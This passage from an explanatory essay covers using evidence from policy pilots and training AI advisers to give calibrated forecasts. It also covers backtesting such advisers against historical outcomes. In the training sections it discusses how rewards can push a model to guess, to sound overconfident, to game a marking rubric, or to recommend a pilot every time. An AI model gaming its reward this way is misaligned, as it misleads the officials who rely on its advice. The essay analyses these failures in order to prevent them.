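| Zero or negative effect | 11% | 25% (4 of 16) |
| Positive but not significant | 23% | 25% (6 of 24) |
| Positive and significant | 47% | 30% (10 of 33) |
| New message | 30% | 12% (6 of 52) |
| Change to an existing message | 41% | 67% (14 of 21) |

Cities were hardly more likely to adopt a message that had clearly worked than one that hadn't. With so few trials, the true difference could still be as large as 26 percentage points, so the evidence may have mattered somewhat. But whether the city already sent a similar message mattered far more. Changing the wording of an existing letter is easy, but when the trial had introduced a new letter, someone had to arrange to keep sending it, which usually didn't happen. The cost of printing and postage doesn't explain this, because the pattern was similar for online messages.

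Coaching would be a new service. If the council acted on a good result only 12% of the time, the trial would be worth twice its cost. The comparison is rough, because a council that has debated a £6 million programme is less likely to forget about it than a department that has tested a letter. The adviser can make the council more likely to act on a good result by attaching coaching to an existing step, such as every jobseeker's first appointment.

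The adviser should also ask for a named person to decide on expansion and a date for the decision. When DellaVigna and colleagues asked city employees what would most help them adopt successful messages, a key answer was for decision-makers to make adoption a priority. The employees ranked this above funding and put stronger evidence near the bottom. Money will matter more for coaching than for letters, so the council should reserve enough for the next stage before the pilot starts. Otherwise, a good result could arrive just after the council has set its budget, and the coaches would leave before the next budget.

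A Brazilian experiment found that evidence can change policy when it reaches the person in charge. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with 1,818 mayors at a convention. They invited a random half to a 45-minute session about trials showing that reminder letters increase tax payments. About 38% of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, attending had increased municipalities' use of such letters by 10 percentage points, from 32%.

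That is a large effect for a 45-minute session, but the policy was cheap and simple, and a third of municipalities already used it. The session may also have worked partly by reminding mayors that unpaid taxes were a problem, although it didn't increase the use of financial incentives for paying taxes. Because most of the invited mayors didn't attend, the invitation raised adoption by only about 4 percentage points. An adviser should ask the official to book a meeting where whoever controls the budget will hear the results in person, since that person may never open a report.

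In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues found that Brazilian officials would pay more for the results of larger studies, but no more for results from countries with incomes closer to Brazil's. So a mayor may need help seeing why a result from elsewhere might not apply.

China's central government has the opposite problem and can be too ready to believe a good result. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, collected 633 policy experiments that central ministries and commissions began between 1980 and 2020. The ministries try a policy in a few places before deciding whether to extend it nationwide, and they extended 54% of the policies they tried. More than 80% of the experiments were in richer-than-average areas. Wang and Yang trace nearly half of this bias to politicians' incentives, such as local leaders' hopes of promotion.

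Local governments also spent almost 5% more on the policy area during an experiment, but did not keep up the extra spending when the policy went national. The central government did not fully allow for either problem. It was more likely to extend a policy when the test sites had received a windfall from land sales during the experiment, which had nothing to do with how good the policy was. After a policy went national, places that resembled the test sites benefited more than others.

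To avoid this, the city should choose pilot offices by lottery, or include all of them. The adviser should also ask managers to record everything the pilot uses, including their own time and any staff they borrow. If coaching costs £360 a head with those included, the break-even point is 3.6 points instead of 3.

### A second stage for coaching

The 60% survival rate is only a guess, and the Kenyan figures show how wide the range can be. If the adviser gives it a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the effect of a full service has a mean of 2.7 points and a standard deviation of about 1.4. Expanding to everyone now would lose an expected £2.5 million over the four years left in the city's plan. Stopping would cost nothing, but there is about a 41% chance that a full service would pay for itself.

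The adviser should suggest a larger second stage that tests ordinary delivery. For 18 months, every office would offer coaching to half of its new registrants, chosen by lottery. The city would hire coaches through its usual recruitment process and at normal pay, and the usual managers would supervise them. About 10,000 people would register in the first six months. The city would compare the two halves of that group a year after they registered, with a standard error of about 1 point on the difference.

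By the formula used for the first trial, this stage is worth about £1.7 million, with two and a half years left to benefit from the result. It would cost about £0.8 million, including £0.3 million for evaluation and the expected loss on the people coached in the meantime. If the adviser were certain that exactly 60% of the effect would survive, the stage would be worth only £0.5 million and the city should stop. The second stage is worth paying for because nobody knows how well ordinary staff will do.

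A gain below 3.1 points would end the programme. The first trial happened to have the same threshold, but this one applies to the service the city would actually run. If the adviser had allowed for a 60% survival rate from the start, the first trial would have needed a gain of 5.7 points to justify coaching everyone. The adviser should admit that mistake, because councillors who agreed to expand above 3.1 points may otherwise suspect it of changing the rules after the fact. It would have been better, before the pilot, to reserve about £4.8 million for a second stage and write the rule so that a good result led to that stage.

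The city should also check whether coached jobseekers are taking jobs from others. It could compare its uncoached jobseekers with similar people in a nearby city, before and after the expansion. If the uncoached group falls behind, the measured gain overstates the benefit. This comparison would detect only a large effect, because the two cities' job markets could diverge for unrelated reasons.

The adviser's reply to the official could be:

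> The trial found a gain of 5.0 points. Allowing for luck, I estimate the gain under pilot conditions at 4.5. I expect a full service to keep about 60% of that, or 2.7 points, which is slightly too little to cover its cost. But the 60% is uncertain, so before you decide whether to stop or coach everyone, I recommend offering coaching to half of new jobseekers for 18 months, chosen by lottery, with coaches you hire and manage in the usual way. If their employment rate after a year is more than 3.1 points higher than that of the other half, I recommend expanding to everyone. Otherwise, I recommend ending the programme. I put the chance of expansion at about 40%.

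## Training a model to give calibrated advice

The replies to the city official came from an ideal adviser. To get similar replies from a real model, a developer has to describe the behaviour and then reward it in training, but common training methods can reward the opposite.

### What developers ask for

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, a model should generally mention uncertainty whenever it would, or should, influence what the user does. A 57% chance that coaching won't pay for itself clearly should influence the official's decision. But unless the user or developer asks for percentages or confidence intervals, the model should use phrases such as "I think" and "avoid quantifying its uncertainty". It may still give a range for a number it isn't sure of. The adviser could therefore tell the official that the gain might be anywhere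 from −1.3 to 6.3 points but, unless asked, could not give the 57% figure, which is probably more useful.

An official can get the percentage by asking for it, and the developer of a policy tool can put that request in the tool's instructions. The wording dates from October 2025, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe later revisions, including one in August 2026 that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

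*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says Anthropic wants its model Claude to have calibrated uncertainty, even where this conflicts with the positions of official bodies, and to state beliefs with neither more nor less confidence "than it actually has". It also treats deliberately vague answers as dishonest when the purpose is to avoid controversy or placate someone. These standards rule out such hedges as well as overconfident prescriptions.

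Neither company's passage on uncertainty mentions social programmes or pilots, and the closest guidance concerns the model's own conduct. When a model lacks information, OpenAI suggests conservative actions that limit irreversible consequences. Askell and colleagues list reversibility and the number of people affected among the things to weigh when an action might do harm. A city that coaches 2,000 people before committing to 20,000 follows the same logic, but a model would have to make that connection itself. Both documents describe aims, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always meet theirs.

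### Why training can produce overconfidence

Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their replies. A rater can't wait a year to find out whether a coaching plan worked, so the rating depends on how the reply reads, and a confident plan may read better. But when OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it reduced both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing", citing user feedback. Users apparently disliked both, so their ratings could push a model towards either hedging or overconfidence.

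Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes higher-reward attempts more likely. For mathematics or code, a program can check the answer and give a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) points out that this encourages a model to guess. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. The guess also earns the same reward however confident the model says it is.

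Penalties for wrong answers have to be the right size to teach a model when to hedge. OpenAI ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It doesn't say that it uses this ranking as a reward. If a developer did, with scores of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, a model with a 51% chance of being right would earn more on average by sounding confident than by hedging. If a confident wrong answer scored −4 instead, hedging would be best between 50% and 75%, and sounding confident would be best only above 75%.

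### A reward for honest probabilities

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the best expected score when it reports the probability it actually believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose coaching has a probability *p* of paying for itself and the model states *q*. The Brier score will be (1 − *q*)² if coaching pays and *q*² if it doesn't, so the expected score is

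*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p* − 2*pq* + *q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The model can't change the last term, *p*(1 − *p*). The term before it is a square, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when *q* = *p*. The honest probability therefore gives the best expected score.

When the probability *p* that coaching pays for itself is 43%, a model that outputs 43% has an expected score of 0.245, and one that outputs 90% has an expected score of 0.466 (lower is better). If coaching does pay for itself, the overconfident model will score better on that one case (0.01 against 0.32). The calibrated model scores better only on average, so training needs many cases.

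In 2025 Damani and others combined this score with the reward for correct answers, in a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and its confidence *q*, and receives

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. By the result above, an answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected reward of *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and then stating its probability honestly. A 10% guess now earns 0.01 if the model calls it a 10% guess, but −0.80 if the model claims to be certain. Guessing still pays slightly, but only when the model admits that it is guessing.

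Damani and others proved this for a particular class of scoring rules, and not every proper rule would work. The logarithmic score, for example, is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster assigned to what happened. If RLCR used that score in place of the Brier score, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would receive an average reward of −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would receive 0. Training could therefore favor deliberately wrong answers.

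An official who asks what to do about truancy may want several options. Puri and colleagues extended RLCR to sets of answers by training a small model, Qwen3-8B, to list three possible diagnoses for a patient, each with a probability. Its lists covered more of the correct diagnoses than three separate replies from a model trained to give one (0.77 against 0.65), but its first choice was right less often (43% against 55%). On programming tasks, both measures improved. A policy adviser trained this way might produce a better shortlist, but its developer should check that its top recommendation hasn't become worse.

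### A score for ranges

RLCR suits questions with a right answer. For a treatment effect, the model has to forecast a number, and other proper rules apply. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) list the continuous ranked probability score for whole distributions and "pinball loss" for percentiles. The interval score, which adds up the pinball losses at the two ends of a range and rescales the total, is easier to explain to an official. For an 80% range it is

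score = width of the range + 10 × the distance by which the result falls outside it.

A lower score is again better. Raising the upper end of the range by one point adds 1 to the score for the extra width, but lowers it by 10 whenever the result lies beyond the new end. Raising it therefore improves the score on average as long as the chance of a result beyond the new end is more than 10%. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the best range runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, as an 80% range should.

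Allowing for the trial's sampling error, the city's forecast gave an 80% range of −1.8 to 6.8 points for the reported result, and the trial reported 5.0. This is how that range would have scored against a narrow one and a very wide one:

| Stated 80% range | Score when the trial reports 5.0 | Expected score before the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 21 | 23.2 |
| −1.8 to 6.8 | 8.6 | 11.9 |
| −20 to 25 | 45 | 45 |

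The narrow range is only one point wide, but it incurs a penalty of 20 for missing the result by 2 points. The widest range scores worst, even though it is almost certain to contain the result.

### Training on real outcomes

Researchers have already used news events to train models with proper scoring rules. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) generated 5,120 yes-or-no questions about politics, economics and business. For each question, the language model Qwen3-32B saw only articles published before a cutoff date and made four attempts, each ending in a probability. A separate model read later articles to determine the outcome. Training then made Qwen more likely to produce attempts like those whose logarithmic score beat the average of the four, and less likely to produce attempts like the others. All the events took place after the end of Qwen's original training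 data, so it couldn't have memorised the outcomes.

On 293 human-written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the Brier score improved by 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179. The calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and how often events happened, fell from 22 percentage points to 10. The trained model also beat a version of Qwen with seven times as many parameters. On 500 test questions generated the same way as the training set, the Brier score improved by 19%.

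The improvement is impressive partly because the original model was so poor. Answering 50% to every question gives a Brier score of 0.25, and the original model did barely better than that on the Metaculus questions. The researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, which offers a platform for generating this kind of training data, though they have released the model and the data for others to check.

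Stronger models have less to gain. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 similar questions. They repeated the training with five proper scoring rules and kept the data, the number of steps and the other settings the same. The results on 965 new questions were:

| Rule used as the reward | Brier score | Calibration error (points) |
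|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 4.3 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 5.7 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 5.4 |
| Beta(2,8), which stresses low probabilities | 0.1677 | 4.5 |
| Beta(8,8), which stresses probabilities near 50% | 0.1731 | 9.5 |
| No extra training | 0.1861 | 11.0 |

All five rules have the same ideal answer, but they give different rewards for getting closer to it. If an event happens, having said 10% instead of 5% increases the reward about seven times as much as having said 55% instead of 50% under the logarithmic rule, but only about twice as much under the Brier rule. Training compares a model's attempts at the same question and makes larger adjustments when their rewards are further apart, so training with the logarithmic rule corrects more strongly for forecasts that gave a real event almost no chance. With unlimited data and training, the models might all reach the same probabilities,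 but they hadn't after 200 steps.

Beta(8,8) gave the worst results of the five rules, although it might look ideal for a policy adviser because many difficult decisions lie near the break-even point. Only 27% of the events in the training data happened, so the model needed to learn to state low probabilities, which Beta(8,8) rewards very little.

The differences between the other four rules are small, and the main comparison trained only one model with each rule, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The logarithmic and Brier models differed more reliably in the kind of error they made. The logarithmic model's forecasts contained less random noise, while the Brier model drew more on information relevant to the outcome, and this pattern held when the researchers trained three models with each rule. As they suggest, low noise matters more when someone acts on a single forecast,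 as the city official would. Extra information matters more for ranking many proposals.

Training also seems to have taught the models how often the events in such questions happen. The trained models stated low probabilities much more often than the original, but became only slightly better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones. The shift towards low probabilities is useful because human forecasters tend to expect too much of social programmes. But the 27% base rate applies to a particular set of news questions. An AI policy adviser has to learn the base rates of social programmes, so it needs to be trained on trials of those programmes.

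### From forecasts to recommendations

In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments and used them to train a model. It matched the spread of human answers in new studies 36% better than the same model without the training. However, Li and Ji's climate experiment showed that a model can reproduce people's answers well and still misjudge what a treatment does, so training for an adviser needs to reward it for predicting the effect itself.

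The rest of this training scheme is a proposal. A developer would build cases from trials. Each case would contain the question as an official might have asked it, the evidence available at the time, the cost and value of the programme, and how long a pilot would take. The developer would hide the trial's result and standard error from the model. The model would reply with a range for the effect and a recommendation to adopt, pilot or decline. The developer would reward the range using the interval score, and the recommendation according to its value in pounds.

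For coaching, a program can work out that value from the trial's result, after combining it with the original forecast to allow for luck. Over the city's five-year plan, and ignoring any loss of effect when the service expands, the three recommendations would be worth:

| Gain reported by the trial | Adopt now | Pilot first | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 points | +£15m | +£12m | £0 |
| 0 points | −£25m | −£0.8m | £0 |
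| Average over all possible results | −£5m | +£6.3m | £0 |

In the first two rows, the best choice in hindsight was to adopt coaching at once or leave it alone, because a pilot costs money to reveal something that is now known. If a developer rewarded the model for naming the best action in hindsight, the model would learn never to recommend a pilot. Rewarding the model for the value of the action it recommends avoids this, because piloting earns the most across many cases with forecasts like the city's.

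A national pension reform could be worth thousands of times as much as a city's coaching programme, so its rewards would dominate the training. The developer should therefore divide each reward by a figure fixed beforehand, such as the programme's annual budget. With coaching's budget of £6 million, the first row becomes 2.5, 2 and 0. Dividing by the spread of rewards across the model's own attempts would be riskier. Turtel and colleagues avoided that common step in their comparison of scoring rules because it makes the size of each training update depend on which forecasts the model happened to produce.

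When an official has supplied the costs, the value of the outcome and the time available, the model should use the value-of-information formula to turn a forecast into a decision. Most officials won't supply all of that, so the model also needs to learn how to make recommendations with incomplete information. Rewarding it for its recommendations would teach it to work out which missing facts could change the decision, ask for those and make reasonable assumptions about the others.

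### A rubric for the rest

No trial result can show whether a reply explained itself well. For that, the developer needs a written rubric, which a person or another model uses to mark the reply. For the coaching case, a reply could earn one mark for each of these:

- It gives the £10,000 value of an extra person in work as the city's judgement, and gives the figure at which the advice would change.
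- It asks whether the job centre already offers coaching, and doesn't ask questions whose answers would make no difference.
- It explains which pilot result would lead the city to expand and which would end the programme.
- It names a specific harm to watch for, such as lost benefit payments.
- Its recommendation follows from its own forecast.

The rubric should carry much less weight than the outcomes. A judge that sees only what the adviser saw can't tell whether coaching will work, and Turtel and colleagues warn in *Future-as-Label* that rewards from such judges can pass on the judges' own biases. A model could also learn to write five sentences that satisfy the rubric without improving its forecasts. The developer can guard against this by giving no marks for general statements such as "monitor unintended consequences", and by having civil servants mark a sample without seeing the judge's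 marks.

### How the training could fail

The most likely failure is that the model always recommends a pilot. A pilot of coaching loses at most about £1 million if the programme is useless, and nobody will call it reckless, so a human rater has little reason to mark down the recommendation. The reward therefore has to include the cost of waiting. When the forecast was a gain of 6 points with a standard deviation of 1.5, a pilot cost the city £5.7 million, nearly all of it in lost benefits.

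The developer also needs plenty of cases where a pilot is the wrong recommendation. It is better to create these by keeping the trials as they are and varying the price than by adding more successful programmes, which would teach the model that programmes usually work. With the same forecast for coaching, the city should decline at £1,500 a head, run a pilot at £300, and at £50 adopt coaching rather than wait a year for a pilot. A model that gives the same advice at all three prices will lose reward.

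Training a model to recommend a pilot every time could also affect its other behaviour. Askell and colleagues worry that if Claude were trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't serve the person, it might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping. A model could plausibly draw the same conclusion from a rule about pilots.

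Ranges can become too wide to use, even though the interval score penalizes width, if the developer checks only how often they contain the result or if a judge rewards answers for sounding humble. Small trials can also lead to wide ranges, because their reported results include sampling error. With 100 people in each group, the standard error is about 7 points, so a calibrated 80% range for the reported result of a coaching trial would run from −7 to 12. The official needs a range for the true effect, so the model should forecast that, and the training program should add the sampling error before scoring the forecast.

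Good calibration in forecasts may not carry over to ordinary advice. In both of the news studies, the model ended its reasoning with a probability, and only that number earned a reward. A model trained this way could still state 43% when asked for a forecast and then write a confident plan when asked for advice. Puri and colleagues found that even a change of format can reduce accuracy. They had trained a model to give one diagnosis with its confidence, and when they asked it to list three instead, its first choice was right 32% of the time, down from 55%. The change caused no such drop on the other two kinds of task.

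One remedy would be to score the prose. A second model, which sees only the finished reply, would estimate the probability a reader would assign to coaching paying for itself, and the adviser would receive the Brier score for that estimate. The second model might put "The programme will pay for itself" at 95%, which would mean a penalty of 0.90 if the programme doesn't. Phrases such as "it might help" are harder to convert because readers interpret them differently. OpenAI's default against percentages would therefore make this training noisier, and the developer of a policy adviser should override that default.

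The shortage of trials may be the hardest problem to fix. The news studies provided thousands of separate events to learn from, but Vivalt's economics questions come from only 36 papers, and questions from the same paper often share a population and a setting. With so few independent studies, it would be hard to tell during training whether a model's 80% ranges contain 80% of results or only 70%.

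Older trials would add hundreds of studies, but the model may have already read their results. If it has, it would score best by recalling each result and giving a very narrow range around it, and it could then give ranges that are too narrow for new programmes. The developer could use news events to teach general calibration, recent trials to teach the size of effects, and invented cases to teach the arithmetic behind a decision. Invented cases can't teach the model anything new about how well coaching works, and nobody knows how much calibration learned from elections and tariffs would help with job-search programmes.

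Finally, the model would learn mostly about what researchers test. They have run many trials of reminder letters and cash payments but almost none of bus networks or planning laws. An adviser rewarded only on small programmes with results within a year may steer officials towards more of them. It may also assume that a reform that works quite differently will have effects as modest as those of letters. The developer could include large reforms whose effects researchers have estimated by comparing similar places, with a wider allowance for error. Where no such estimates exist, the developer can reward the reply only through the rubric, which should give marks for telling the official that the forecast has no comparable record behind it.

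## Checking the advice against historical policy outcomes

Before a city relies on an AI adviser, it can test the adviser on past decisions whose results are known. In this *backtest*, the adviser answers the questions officials faced, without seeing what happened next, and evaluators compare its answers with the results. This takes days, while waiting for the results of new decisions can take years. The main difficulty is that a language model may have read the results during training.

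### Running a backtest

A backtest of policy advice has five steps:

1. Choose cases by a rule that ignores results, such as every trial of an employment programme that researchers registered in 2025.
2. Write each question as the official would have faced it, with the costs, the deadline and the evidence available on that date.
3. Remove the outcome and anything written after that date.
4. Record the adviser's forecast, its 80% range and its recommendation to adopt, pilot or decline.
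5. Score all three, and score some simple rules on the same cases.

People who choose cases from memory tend to choose triumphs and scandals. A register of planned trials is a better source, because researchers usually add their trials before they have results. Some cases will still drop out. Of Vivalt's 100 candidate records, only 39 had both fresh results and a detailed enough plan. Evaluators should report how many cases they lost, since researchers may never write up the disappointing ones.

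Selecting questions with hindsight can also give away the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A forecaster that knows the backtest is taking place in 2025 can rule out "yes", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Similarly, if evaluators in 2026 ask whether various pilots will lead to national programmes by 2030, and include only the cases that are already settled, nearly every answer will be yes, because most "no" answers can't be confirmed until 2030.

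Questions that researchers write from news reports can be far too specific. One asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Evaluators can avoid this by writing policy questions from documents of the time, such as the minutes of the meeting where officials discussed the proposal.

Search tools also leak information about later events, even with a date filter. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous during the pandemic. Giving the adviser a fixed folder of old documents is safer than giving it a search engine with a date filter.

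A mediocre score can look impressive if it isn't compared with the score of a simple prediction rule. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o could predict from short descriptions which of 10,000 bills had passed each house of the US Congress. GPT-4o was right 91.2% of the time for the House and 92.5% for the Senate. But so few bills passed that always predicting failure would have been right 92.6% and 94.0% of the time.

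Evaluators should compare the adviser's forecast with "no effect" and with the average result of similar trials. They should compare its forecast range with a fixed-width range based on how much the results of similar trials have varied, and its recommendation with "always adopt", "always pilot" and "always decline". The recommendation needs its own score because a good forecaster can still make poor decisions. Xu and colleagues say the M6 forecasting competition highlighted this distinction in investing.

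### When the model already knows the result

Leakage occurs when the answers appear in a model's training data or prompt. Ludwig and colleagues checked for it by giving GPT-4o the first half of each bill's description and asking for the rest. The model reproduced 344 descriptions word for word, so they were almost certainly in its training data.

A much vaguer memory can also distort a backtest. Suppose a forecast for coaching made without any memory of the result is 2.5 points and the trial's result is 5.0, so the squared error is 6.25. A model with a vague memory of the trial's success might forecast 3.75, halfway to the result, which cuts the squared error by three-quarters, to 1.56. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, derive this relationship and conclude that leakage inflates scores most on widely reported events with surprising outcomes. Backtests on famous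 policy failures are therefore especially prone to inflated scores.

Telling a model to ignore later events doesn't solve the problem. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only information from before 2023. Some of the events happened before the models' training ended and others afterwards. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in accuracy between the two groups of questions. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but 33% for politics. The models' written reasoning almost never referred to later events, so an evaluator reading it would usually have found nothing wrong.

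Some of the remaining gap may come from a model's knowledge going stale rather than from leakage. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their training ended, when leakage was impossible. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions. A fall in accuracy after the cutoff therefore doesn't prove leakage. To tell the two apart, evaluators can look for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, or compare the model with one whose training ended earlier. Both methods work best with many cases around the cutoff, which policy trials don't provide.

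The cleanest remedy is to use only results that came out after the model's training ended, but developers' stated cutoff dates are approximate. Paleka and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 could describe a mid-November meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi when told that its cutoff was November. The model may have guessed the date from earlier reports, but its release date is still a safer boundary than its stated cutoff. A later boundary leaves fewer cases to test. Only 21 papers were recent enough for the newest model that Vivalt tested, and a model released next month would have almost none.

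Researchers have also trained models only on text from before a chosen date, so that anything that happened later can be used as a fair test. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes models of this kind with up to 4 billion parameters, whose language comprehension approaches that of LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023. They are far weaker than any model a city would consult, so we can learn little from their scores about the adviser a city would use. Old texts can also contain modern additions. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google".

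Models that could not have seen most of the answers are more useful as a comparison. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter was above 2%. They measured how often a model rated a strong quarter above a weak one, where random guessing would score 50%. Models that could not have seen most of the answers scored up to 64%, because they had general expectations about dates and eras. Six of seven modern models did better than a model with no access to the answers, which is good evidence of memory. Comparing them with random guessing would have overstated how much they remembered.

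Evaluators can also disguise the cases by removing names, places and dates. This worked well for stock prices in *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), where attempts to identify both the company and the date succeeded at most 1.5% of the time. Policies are harder to disguise because their details can identify them. For example, a programme that pays poor rural mothers when their children attend school is recognisable as PROGRESA even if the description doesn't mention Mexico.

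Disguise also removes information the adviser needs. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a model read transcripts of companies' conference calls and predict credit downgrades. All the calls took place after the model's training ended, so memory could not have helped, yet the model predicted better from the full transcripts than from disguised ones. As the researchers point out, 10,000 layoffs mean different things at a failing retailer and a profitable technology company. Likewise, removing the city's name from a coaching proposal hides how good the city's job centre is.

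It is worth asking the model whether it recalls a result, since this takes little effort. Vivalt's models recalled some results from papers that the screening had already excluded. But a denial is only weak evidence that the model doesn't remember the result. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) reports that three models, asked for published survey figures and allowed to answer "unknown", did so all 180 times. Without that option, two of the models gave figures slightly closer to the truth than their ordinary estimates, so they may have remembered something.

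A model's accurate forecasts can be mistaken for memorized results. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) flags a study as possibly contaminated if a model can reproduce its effect to within 0.05 SD. Half of GPT-6 Astra's forecasts of fresh results came within 0.053 SD, so a similar rule would have discarded nearly half of its genuine forecasts.

Governments and firms can also find clean cases in their own files. Ludwig and colleagues note that confidential documents can't have entered a public collection of training text. A ministry with 200 unpublished evaluations could test an adviser on all of them, as long as nobody has pasted them into a chatbot whose developer trains on conversations.

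### A test on forty famous policies

In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) tested four models on 40 published policy evaluations, on subjects from minimum wages to concealed handguns. The cases were deliberately famous, so they were expected to be in the models' training data. The test therefore measures how well models use known findings, which is still part of an adviser's job, rather than how well they predict unknown outcomes.

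Fourteen of the questions had yes-or-no answers, such as whether a minimum wage increase had reduced employment. The other 26 asked whether an outcome would have increased, decreased or not changed significantly without the policy. Each model answered every question ten times under each of five prompts, for a total of 8,000 trials. The models answered 79.6% of trials correctly, with 98.7% correct on the yes-or-no questions and 69.3% on the others. GPT-5.2 had the highest overall accuracy at 96.3%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (79.8%), Claude Opus 4.6 (74.7%) and GPT-4.1 (67.6%).

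The prompt mattered about as much as the model:

| Prompt | All questions | Questions about direction |
|---|---|---|
| Structured analysis of causes | 96.1% | 94.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 93.1% |
| Plain question | 80.8% | 72.0% |
| "You are an experienced econometrician" | 68.6% | 53.3% |
| False consensus that the policy had no effect | 57.1% | 34.2% |

These scores look less impressive next to two simple rules. Always answering "no" would have scored 100% on the 14 yes-or-no questions, because the right answer to all of them was "no". Always answering "decrease" would have scored 54% on direction. Together, the two rules get 70% of the cases right, more than GPT-4.1 did. Nobody could have known in advance to use these rules, but they would not have scored well on a benchmark with balanced answers.

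The expert prompt made the models answer cautiously. Under that prompt, 65% of their wrong answers on direction were "no significant change". That was not the correct answer to any of the 26 questions, so this caution could only lower their scores. For ordinary social programmes, many of which have little or no effect, the same caution would often have been right.

The false-consensus prompt is more worrying for an adviser. It described analysts who believed the policy had made no difference, and the models' answers often followed that view despite published evidence against it. An official who mentions a colleague's doubts could get the same kind of answer.

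The questions about direction of change were also confusing. When Israeli daycare centres began fining parents for late pickups, lateness rose. Without the fines, it would have been lower, so the benchmark's answer is "decrease". A model that knows the study could still answer "increase" by describing what the fines did, or "no significant change" because lateness would have stayed at its earlier level. The models were right on this case only 39% of the time.

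In He's interpretation, the models know such findings but fail to use them when they conflict with intuition. Accuracy didn't depend on how often other researchers had cited a study, and step-by-step reasoning helped more on obvious cases than on counter-intuitive ones. However, the models got only 68% of the obvious questions about direction right, compared with 69% of the counter-intuitive ones. Confusing wording can explain the failures on obvious cases, which a conflict with intuition can't, and it would also explain why step-by-step reasoning helped so much. The questions in a backtest should therefore simply ask what the policy did.

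### How many cases a check needs

The models gave 8,000 answers, but these are evidence about only 40 policies. Taking each model's most common answer over ten attempts raised accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%, because the models tended to repeat their mistakes.

The same limit applies to checks of calibration. If an adviser's 80% ranges contain 80% of results, the share measured in a backtest of *n* independent cases has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ *n*). For 36 papers with one question each, this is 6.7 percentage points, so chance alone could move the measured share about 13 points in either direction, to between 67% and 93%. With 21 papers, the margin is 17 points.

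Suppose an adviser's 80% ranges contain only 75% of results. To have an 80% chance of detecting that 5-point error, evaluators need about 2.8² × 0.16 ÷ 0.05², or 500 independent cases. They need about 125 to detect a 10-point error.

Asking more questions about each paper adds limited information because the answers are related. Vivalt's 36 papers supplied 1,459 questions, or about 41 each, but if a programme does unexpectedly well, many of its outcomes will fall outside the forecast ranges. With a correlation of 0.3 between questions from the same paper, and equal numbers from each, the design effect would be 1 + 39.5 × 0.3, or about 13. The 1,459 questions would then give as much information as about 113 independent ones, and the margin of error would be 7 points, rather than the 2 points an evaluator would report by treating them all as independent. At that correlation, even thousands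 of questions per paper would not give more information than 120 independent cases.

The 36 papers came from less than eleven months of new results. At that rate, collecting 500 would take more than a decade, and the model would be obsolete long before then. Large technology firms could collect that many much sooner from their own unpublished experiments, though most of those would test changes to websites.

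Small backtests can also miss leakage, so finding none is weak evidence that there is none. When Arunkumar and colleagues used models to help forecast US growth over 50 quarters, models that might have memorized the outcomes changed the typical error by a few percent, but the smallest change the comparison could reliably detect was about 9% to 13%.

### Scoring recommendations by regret

Evaluators can compare a forecast directly with a trial's result, but to score a recommendation they need to estimate its regret, which is the difference in value between the recommended action and the best action in hindsight.

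Here are three invented cases. Each covers five years, and a pilot takes one year and has a net cost of £0.4 million.

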